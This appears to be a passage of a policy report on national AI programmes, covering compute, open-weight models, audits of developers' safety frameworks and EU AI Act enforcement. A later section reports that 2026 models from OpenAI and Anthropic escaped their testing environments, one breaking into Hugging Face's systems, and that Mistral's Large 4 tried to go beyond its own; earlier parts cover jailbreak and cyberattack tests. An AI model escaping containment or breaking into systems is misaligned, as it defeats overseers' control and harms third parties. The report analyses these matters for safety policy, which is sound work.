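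SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the models in South Korea's competition, took about a third as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5. According to the CNAS index, the model uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. At the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, that is 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations. On compute alone, South Korea's developers were not far from the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.5, which trails the frontier by months. They probably lacked know-how, which Woodward and Rogoyski say money alone does not buy.

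The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than most national ones. Epoch AI found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, while Britain's AI Security Institute had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate open-weight models' lag by almost a factor of two.

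A model that lags behind the leaders can still be dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In a second test, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the most capable closed models did about 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards. With those safeguards on, as they are for ordinary customers, the closed models would be less useful for an attack.

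A national model that trails the frontier by two or three years probably cannot do any of this yet. The lag only postpones the danger. But if a programme is 26 months behind the frontier and open-weight models are seven months behind, the national model will reach a given capability 19 months after anyone could first download it. By then it adds little to the risk of misuse, although its developer could still deploy it carelessly.

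The premise that national models are capable enough to matter (F4) is therefore weak for most programmes that train from scratch. South Korea's frontier project is the most likely exception. Its planned $3.5 billion exceeds the $1 to $3 billion that Woodward and Rogoyski expect a frontier model to cost in late 2027.

### Models adapted from strong open weights

A team can close most of that gap by downloading a strong open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning one for a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, which is about the budget Taiwan had for TAIDE. A programme of that size could start from Kimi K3 and have a near-frontier model immediately, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need far more hardware to run than a model with 8 billion.

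Few governments, if any, seem to have done this. Of the roughly 63 national model projects in the CNAS index, 25 disclose a base model, and 14 of those use Llama. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, but by mid-2026 the index listed only two of them, Alibaba and 01.AI, as suppliers of base models, in six countries in total. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai, whose GLM models lead Epoch's and AISI's cyber tests, was among them. But Chinese base models were almost absent before 2025, so this could change quickly.

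Adapting Kimi K3 would make a national model far more capable without necessarily making the world more dangerous, because an attacker could already download the original and strip out its safeguards. The extra danger would come from what the government did next, such as connecting the model to tax or hospital records and letting it act on its own, or training it further in a dangerous skill. For example, a defence ministry that fine-tuned an open-weight model to find flaws in software would create a capability that nobody could download before, and might have only a handful of people to test it.

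### Whether programmes take resources from safety

To support F1 (that programmes take scarce resources from better uses) on safety grounds, critics must show that a resource is scarce, that it would otherwise have gone to safety, and that dividing it does more harm than good. Whether these conditions hold differs for compute, engineers and safety specialists.

Compute is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, even though Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. National developers use very little of this supply. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on at most 1,536 GPUs, equal to 1.5 percent of one frontier cluster. It procured the GPUs itself, and they would most likely have gone to another company's commercial service otherwise.

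Critics have a better case about public supercomputers, because some of the university teams that compete for time on them study safety. But Cosine's 500,000 GPU hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for only about 100 hours, or 1 percent of a year. Public compute can also serve safety research directly, though how much goes to safety depends on who allocates the time. It is especially useful to researchers outside the companies that own most of the world's chips.

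Dividing compute among countries limits how capable their models can be. Twenty countries that each had a machine like Isambard-AI would together have as many GPUs as one frontier cluster, but none could train a frontier model alone. This is a setback for anyone who wants national models to replace American ones (D3), but it does little harm to safety. Twenty weak models are less dangerous than one strong one, and many safety experiments, including the jailbreak tests of Typhoon, need only small models.

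Engineers are scarce as well. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Chatham House finds that middle powers can attract talented people but often fail to keep them. Its example is DeepMind, a British company that Google bought for around $500 million in 2014. Specialists then steadily moved to the United States or left British universities for better-paid work.

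Most of these engineers would not have worked on safety anyway. Someone who left a Korean national project would be more likely to join another Korean technology company or help a frontier developer build more capable models. The pull of American developers may also have weakened. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. A national programme may therefore employ people who would have stayed in their own country without it.

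Supporters add that national programmes bring new people into the field. The University of Cape Town, for instance, received a grant of about $4.2 million for shared AI computing. The university aims to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third, from at least five institutions. These are targets, and they do not measure how many users would otherwise have stayed out of AI or will go on to study safety. Some who do well may follow DeepMind's researchers abroad.

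F1 is strongest for safety specialists, because most of those a national developer hires would otherwise do safety work elsewhere. Hiring them moves that work to a model that may need it less than the foreign models people already use. Dividing experts also matters more than dividing GPUs, because a serious test needs several kinds of knowledge. Suppose a country group has 20 specialists and a competent team needs at least five, covering biology, cyberattacks, model training and the local language. The 20 could form four teams, but if ten national developers hired two each, none would have a complete team.

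Public data on safety staff are too poor to show how much of this happens. The CNAS index lists each project's budget, chips and partners, but not the number of people working on safety. Chatham House discusses the shortage of people who can govern AI, but doesn't count them. A count of each developer's safety specialists, with their previous jobs, would be more useful evidence than any of the compute figures. For example, SK Telecom's programme has added to the world's safety expertise if it trained its own network-security staff as testers, but if it recruited them from an AI security institute, it has mostly moved that expertise to a less important place.

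### The fixed cost of testing

If testing costs the same whatever the size of the model, it also takes a larger share of a small programme's budget. For illustration, if serious testing for dangerous capabilities cost $10 million, it would take 67 percent of GPT-NL's $15 million, 19 percent of SEA-LION's $52 million and 1 percent of a $1 billion programme. It would have cost more than the entire budget of Taiwan's TAIDE.

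Actual costs are hard to find. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, together with training people to operate and adapt AI systems, costs a country on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year. Some tests cost far less to run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Most of the cost of serious testing is therefore probably in designing the tests and paying experts to run them and interpret the results.

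Developers can share the cost of design. If ten developers split the $10 million and each spent another $1 million on tests in its own language, each would pay $2 million, which is 13 percent of GPT-NL's budget and 4 percent of SEA-LION's. Government testers already do some of this work for free. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it, so a national team that adapted Kimi K3 could start from their findings and focus on what its own training changed.

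Models also probably don't all need the same tests. A tester can start with easy tasks and stop if the model fails them, which might take a few days for a weak model trained from scratch. The fixed cost of testing is a bigger problem for cheap adaptations of strong models, because these need the full range of tests and their developers may have the smallest budgets.

### Dependence on one chip supplier

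Nearly all of these programmes depend on Nvidia, directly or through the models they adapt. Dale put the company's share of the global AI GPU market at around 80 percent in 2025. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and its true share is probably higher, because some entries do not specify a chip. SK Telecom's consortium includes a Korean AI chip company, Rebellions, but trained A.X K1 on Nvidia H200 GPUs.

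Japan's Fugaku-LLM shows that a country can train a modest model without Nvidia's chips, but alternatives on a larger scale are scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power inside China, at least by the chips' rated performance. Yet Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which leaves little for other countries. Buying from Huawei is also politically difficult. Malaysia announced in May 2025 that its national AI system would use Huawei's servers, then retracted the plan under American pressure. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) argues that countries without complete sovereignty need not depend on the United States or China, but it is hard to see how they could avoid both when buying chips.

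Twenty national models offer little protection against an American halt to chip exports if all twenty developers buy from Nvidia. CNAS concludes that governments that build their own data centres to escape American cloud companies only move their dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

This move still helps, because a halt to chip sales takes effect slowly. Chips already in a national data centre would keep working, so the country could keep running its current model but would lose the means to train the next one. It would have perhaps a few years, until the chips aged, to find another supplier or settle the dispute. A government gains much less if a foreign company runs the data centre. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" AI cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs in the emirate, but its operator is Oracle, an American company that must obey American orders.

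## Audits of developers' safety practice

Auditors examine what a developer does before release, such as which dangers it tests for and who can stop a launch, whereas the jailbreak tests of Typhoon and the Nordic model measured how finished models behaved. The auditors' findings are direct evidence on F2, the premise that new developers do less on safety than established ones. Auditors work mostly from published documents, especially frontier safety frameworks, in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

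### What a framework contains

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It compares them on nine elements:

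1. thresholds of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk
2. security against theft of the model's parameters
3. safeguards against misuse of the released model
4. conditions for halting a release
5. conditions for halting development
6. tests that draw out everything the model can do
7. a timetable for testing
8. oversight from inside and outside the company
9. a procedure for updating the framework

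Most frameworks rely on an if-then rule. OpenAI's, for example, has two capability thresholds. If a model crosses the lower one, "High", OpenAI may not release it until safeguards are in place. If it crosses the upper one, "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. The rule works only if the tests are demanding enough to reveal what the model can do and somebody has the authority to enforce the result.

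Six of the twelve frameworks contain all nine elements. Five belong to American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft), and the sixth belongs to G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. G42 sets one threshold at the point where a model could enable someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon.

Even complete frameworks differ in which dangers they cover. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's adds radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, misalignment and the automation of AI research. A model that greatly sped up AI research could therefore trigger safeguards at Google DeepMind but not at Meta. Safety practice was already fragmented among the established American developers, so national programmes did not cause all of the fragmentation that critics describe in F3.

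### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve documents for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks.

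Each criterion earns between 0 percent, if the framework does not mention the matter, and 100 percent, if the framework meets the highest standard. A firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". If s is a company's score on criterion k and w is the criterion's weight, the company's total and the "peer ceiling" are

total = Σ wₖ sₖ

ceiling = Σ wₖ × (highest sₖ of any company)

The ceiling is the score a hypothetical company would get if, on each point, it adopted the best provision written by any of the twelve companies. All figures in the table are percentages.

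| Heading | Median | Peer ceiling | Anthropic | G42 | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 | 47 | 26 | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17 | 39 | 21 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| Treating them | 21 | 54 | 41 | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| Governance | 20 | 75 | 49 | 38 | 18 | 7 |
| Overall | 18 | 54 | 34 | 24 | 10 | 8 |

The ceiling of 54 percent is triple the median, which Stelling and colleagues take as a sign that companies could do much better by adopting provisions their peers already have. The gap is widest in governance, where a company can copy long-established arrangements such as internal audit without waiting for new research.

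The ceiling probably overstates what is achievable, because picking the highest score on each criterion also picks out generous marking. If all twelve companies were equally good and marking errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the twelve marks would exceed the true value by about 16 points on average. Stelling and colleagues checked marks for consistency across companies, which should keep the errors smaller than that. The gap between the median and the ceiling is 36 points, so most of it is likely to be real.

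Three of the companies can count as national developers: G42, South Korea's Naver and Canada's Cohere. They came third, eleventh and twelfth. Naver's and Cohere's low scores support F2. G42's score of 24 percent counts against it, since Google DeepMind scored only 20, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. G42's result does show that a newcomer with expert help can write a framework that compares well with those of much larger companies.

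The scores also assess only the written frameworks, not whether companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report of test results that its framework had promised, yet the framework still scored 16 percent, close to the median. A score can understate a company's precautions too, because the company may take some that it never writes down. The graders did not judge whether a promised process would work, so a company could score well for having thresholds even if it had set them too high to catch anything.

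### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, which are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including results on safety benchmarks, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

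| Company | Country | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
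| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the index's text but a C in its summary table. The C fits OpenAI's score better, because a C+ requires a score of at least 2.3.

The institute argues that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one, since one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. The grades support the claim that the problem is global, as no company scored above a C+ overall or above a D+ in existential safety. The evidence against regional differences is weaker. xAI, the American company that failed, missed a passing grade by 0.05 points, so with slightly more lenient grading no American company would have failed. The top four companies are all American, and the American average is 1.78, compared with 0.74 for the Chinese companies. The European result comes from one French company, which is little evidence about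 Europe as a whole.

The failures correlate more closely with a company's age than with its region. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023, are the three youngest companies in the index. F2 would predict this, but nine companies are a small sample, and young companies also differ from older ones in size and income.

Willingness to answer the survey may also explain some of the ranking. The five companies that answered it hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions about safety, but answering also gave the experts evidence they could credit, and survey participation is itself one of the index's indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which the institute itself campaigns for. These are only two of the ten indicators in one domain, so they cannot account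 for a gap as large as Mistral's.

In an AFP report carried by Boursorama, *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Mistral objects that the index suits closed models and penalises open-weight ones, whose users decide on deployment and can build the controls their setting requires. The company also said that it complies with the European Union's AI Act. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that Mistral had chosen not to answer the survey.

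The objection is partly valid for safeguards that a developer runs on its own servers, because they don't protect a copy that a user has downloaded. It does not explain the last-place ranking, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish open-weight models and scored higher. Many of the indicators, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting whistleblowers, apply equally to open-weight and closed models. Testing before release matters even more for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

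Missing safety documents are harder to interpret when the company is Chinese. Chinese law requires providers to file their algorithms and carry out security assessments before deployment, so they have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of these rules to help them account for this. But it found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so a missing framework still leaves a gap on the most serious dangers.

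Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both the index and Stelling and colleagues' study. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in the study, which assessed the text of their frameworks, but well behind it in the index. Judging companies by their commitments can therefore produce a different ranking from judging them by their tests, research and record.

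### What national developers publish

Neither audit was designed to study national programmes, and the coverage is patchy. The table combines their findings with METR's list. TII is the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi organisation that makes Falcon.

| Developer | Framework | Danger tests | Outside testing and reporting channels | Latest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (Emirates) | Published; all 9 elements | Thresholds for biological and cyber threats | Promises oversight | December 2025 |
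| Naver (South Korea) | Published; 5 of 9 elements | A timetable but no capability thresholds | Promises oversight | December 2025 |
| Cohere (Canada) | Published; 4 of 9 elements | No capability thresholds or timetable | Promises oversight | December 2025 |
| TII (Emirates) | None, despite its Seoul pledge | Not assessed | Not assessed | December 2025 |
| Mistral (France) | None, despite its Seoul pledge | Little before June 2026; cyber results in October | Governments and companies tested Large 4; no published whistleblowing policy in June | October 2026 |
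| LG (South Korea), Sarvam (India), Apertus (Switzerland) | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | – |

The blanks for the three developers in the last row are gaps in the audits and are not evidence about the developers' conduct. Apertus publishes everything about its model, so anyone with the skill can test it without asking permission. Few of the companies with frameworks allow this. Criteria that reward written commitments would give little credit for that openness.

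The table mostly records shortfalls. Naver and Cohere lack elements that most of their peers include, and TII and Mistral had not published the frameworks they promised. Cohere's framework also shows some fragmentation. It concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, and explicitly excludes nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because Cohere considers research on these risks still immature. A Canadian bank may find Cohere's tests more useful than Anthropic's, but it cannot compare the two sets of results.

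Mistral both falls short on safety practice and takes a different approach to it. In 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against a policy the user writes in ordinary language. According to *Mistral met en open source Shieldstral*, the model runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, though nobody outside Mistral had confirmed the company's performance figures. It could help a small national team without safety engineers. It fits Mistral's view that users should build their own controls, but it gives no protection against users who choose not to install it.

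An older outside test, MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, rates the model and its output filter together as "Very Good" in French across all the test's hazard categories, including weapons of mass destruction. Someone who downloads the model without the filter gets less protection.

Mistral tested its newest model, Large 4, more thoroughly. In October 2026 it offered a preview but held back the parameters until security tests were complete, as ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports. During the preview, it planned to give some cybersecurity experts and state authorities a version with fewer safeguards, according to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*. It published the parameters on 29 October, and reports that the released version refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, compared with 94 percent for Kimi K3 and 87 percent for GLM-5.3.

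This is better practice than the index found in June, but Mistral measured the refusal rate itself, and anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. Mistral's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, says in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that access is "impossible to contain" once the model is out. With a framework, outsiders would have known in advance what test result, if any, would have stopped the release.

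### Whether less capable models need the same practice

Frameworks already make allowance for weaker models by applying their strictest duties only when a model crosses a threshold. Typhoon's developers could therefore follow the same rule as the developers of an adapted Kimi K3, who would have far more to do under it.

Some safety practices would achieve little for many national developers. Protecting a model's parameters from theft makes no sense if the developer publishes them, and very little if the model is a light adaptation of one that anyone can download. A grader who marks down an open-weight developer for poor protection against theft is penalising something that adds no danger, so Mistral's complaint about closed-model criteria is fair on this point.

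Other precautions matter at any level of capability. The lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves involve systems that are not superhuman, and the Nordic model produced harmful replies without a jailbreak. A national developer therefore needs to test for ordinary harms in its own language and give users and staff a way to report them, even if it never builds a model that could help with a weapon.

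Small teams do not have to write all this from scratch. METR (2025) has published a sample framework that covers standards for testers, monitoring after release, readiness for serious incidents and reports on models that a company uses only internally. A developer could copy most of the text and spend its limited money on the tests. Using the same definitions as other developers would also make its results easier to compare with theirs.

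Mistral has a weak case for lighter safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's models could find the same software flaws as Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced cyber model. If he is right, Mistral needs safeguards comparable to Anthropic's, most of which are impossible with an open-weight release. If he exaggerated, lighter safeguards are easier to justify, but there is also more reason to buy from Anthropic instead.

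The evidence since then puts Large 4 between the two. In Mistral's published blind comparisons, graders preferred Large 4's code to that of the leading Chinese open-weight models, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's 78 percent of the time. Coding skill is only a rough guide to skill in attacking software. A model this capable still needs the full range of cyber tests, however far it is from the frontier.

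### Established developers as a baseline

F2 compares newcomers with established developers but does not show whether the established ones are safe. The best framework in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 34 percent. In the index, experts complained that no company runs controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for a period.

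Tests can themselves do harm. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments, and OpenAI's broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. The index had given OpenAI its highest mark for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its tests. The six indicators in that domain cover whether a company runs tests, how hard it pushes the model and whether outsiders take part, but not whether the model can escape the test environment.

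Stock says Large 4 also tried to go beyond its testing environment, but that software contained the attempts. This is one company's account of its own model, and a less capable model may be easier to contain. Still, a national developer may handle dangerous tests as well as a famous one. As national developers take on more demanding cyber tests, there will be more laboratories where a model could escape, and some will be running such tests for the first time.

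Developers that copy established practice also copy its gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0 and 10 percent on procedures for finding kinds of danger that nobody has yet identified, and below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. If twenty national developers adopted the same template and tested for the same few dangers, all of them could miss the same new one. Similarly, a contractor that sets up test environments for several developers could make the same mistake in each.

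That is an argument for varying some of the tests while keeping definitions and reporting duties common. If developers agree on what counts as serious help with a biological weapon, they can test for it in different ways and still compare their conclusions. A Thai team that devised its own attacks in Thai might find a weakness that every American test had missed, and other developers could use the result at once if it were reported in a shared format.

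The leaders' commitments have also become less firm. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model proves too dangerous. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's framework before the company made this change in February 2026, so its score of 34 percent may now be too high. Some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. For example, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

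Such clauses give critics of national programmes an argument that does not appear in F2. A national developer that released a near-frontier model without safeguards could lead the leading developers to relax their own safety requirements, even if nobody misused the national model. Large 4 or a model from South Korea's frontier project might have this effect, but a Welsh-language model would not. The leading developers could remove the risk themselves by making their commitments unconditional again.

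## Laws, commitments and testing bodies: are common standards weakening?

National programmes could weaken common standards (premise F3) by adding incompatible rules or by tempting governments to be lenient with developers they have funded. Companies' own frameworks give little protection against either, because a company can change its framework at any time. Common minimum standards would have to come from law, joint commitments by companies, or public testing bodies that use the same methods.

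### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

The most detailed comparison of laws is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper from August 2026. It surveys the statutes, guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen middle powers and the European Union for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It does not cover American or Chinese law.

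The researchers generally made one record for each section of a document. They noted who bore the duty, whether the wording meant "must" or "should", and whether the document was binding law, guidance, a strategy or an unpassed bill. They also noted when a complete search of an area found nothing. In total, they recorded 382 provisions from 101 documents and 205 confirmed absences. Claude models helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each record against the original text.

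Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. (This count, from the paper's results table, credits Germany with EU law. Without that credit it is fifteen, the figure in the paper's conclusion.) But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. The researchers say that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force", meaning that governments write about the same subjects but few oblige anyone to act.

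The gap is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model: one in the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. Yet the paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. This contradiction matters because South Korea has one of the most ambitious national programmes. The team had no proficient Korean reader and relied on AI-assisted translation, so a Korean lawyer would be a better authority on what Article 30 requires.

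Governments also describe the same danger, loss of control, in incompatible ways. Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, while New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. A developer that satisfied one of these could not use the result to satisfy another, which is fragmentation in the sense of F3.

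It is harder to blame national programmes for the weakening of common standards. Countries with programmes differ widely in how much binding law they have. South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and India have some, Japan and Switzerland have none, and South Africa has no provisions, binding or otherwise. Older institutions seem a likelier cause. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies in the dataset existed before they took on AI, and they brought their own procedures. In South Korea, for example, the only provision on reporting serious AI incidents comes from the financial supervisor and covers only financial companies.

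A survey taken at one date also cannot show that standards are weakening. That would require repeating the survey, which the researchers recommend doing after a year.

The study measures law and official guidance, but developers may behave quite differently. Japan has no binding provision in the dataset, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the Emirates that ignored the central bank's AI guidance would risk its licence, though the guidance is formally soft law. Conversely, a strict law changes little if nobody enforces it. The EU also does well partly because the researchers drew some of their categories from the EU's own Act.

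### The European Union's duties

The EU's rules are the strongest candidate for a common minimum standard because they apply to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Switzerland, the home of Apertus, has almost no AI law of its own, and an expert who reviewed the Swiss findings attributed this to reliance on the reach of the EU's rules.

The Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also deal with large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must also run adversarial tests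 and report serious incidents. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk, which helps many national developers.

The EU and South Korea both rely largely on training compute to decide which models face strict duties. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can contest this. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and its duties apply only to models that are also state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the strict duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

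Most national models fall below both compute thresholds. Training SK Telecom's A.X K1 took about a fifth of the compute set by the European threshold and a fiftieth of that set by the Korean one. Cosine's 500,000 GPU hours would provide about 7 × 10²³ operations if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It is reasonable for weak models to fall below the thresholds, but compute is a poor guide to capability. By Epoch AI's estimate, the near-frontier Kimi K2.5 also falls below the European threshold. Both the EU and South Korea can designate models individually, which would cover such cases if officials noticed the model in time.

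The EU's minimum standards are more likely to miss adapted models, which many national developers build. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A team that adds Thai to a Llama model uses far less, yet the jailbreak tests of Typhoon suggest that such adaptations can leave a model with much weaker safeguards than the original.

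### The Code of Practice and its enforcement

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the safety chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Developers who follow the safety chapter produce a safety framework, search for systemic risks and set out scenarios of how those risks might occur. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Cohere signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

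The legal effect of signing the Code is disputed. UGGC Avocats, a law firm, wrote in 2025 that signatories should have a presumption of compliance. The twenty-jurisdiction mapping argues that only formal European standards can confer that presumption, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The Commission has confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. A developer can therefore cite the Code as evidence of compliance but cannot be certain that it will suffice. Legislators have also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so the Code's detailed measures apply only to companies that adopt them.

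Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on AI model providers. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine would be minor for Google but would exceed GPT-NL's entire budget.

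The Commission first used its powers later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had published no summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks about compliance, so even the lighter duties were evidently not yet common practice.

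In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, including how each company had changed its practices afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to go further and build its own capacity to check compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A national developer just below the compute threshold would have a reason to undercount its compute.

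### Summit promises and the institutes' network

Companies' joint commitments cover some developers that EU law may miss. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The first sixteen signatories included Mistral, Cohere, Naver, Samsung, G42 and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. This was an attempt to hold new and established developers to one standard, but Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute had not kept their promise by December 2025. None of the three teams left in South Korea's competition had signed.

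At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Indian developers, including Sarvam and BharatGen, took part. National developers are well placed to contribute to this work because they know their own languages. But the promises are less demanding than those made in Seoul, because a company can keep them without saying which test results would make it hold back a model.

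Governments also cooperate on testing through an international network set up in 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice.

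The guidance could make results comparable, but the network cannot require developers to use it. Eleven jurisdictions in the mapping have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's institute, one of the most active, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

| Candidate for a common floor | What it asks for | National developers it reaches | Force |
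|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on all general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Any that places its own model on the EU market | Binding, with fines |
| EU duties on systemic-risk models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Those above 10²⁵ operations or designated individually | Binding, with fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed measures for meeting both sets of duties | Signatories such as Mistral and Cohere | Voluntary |
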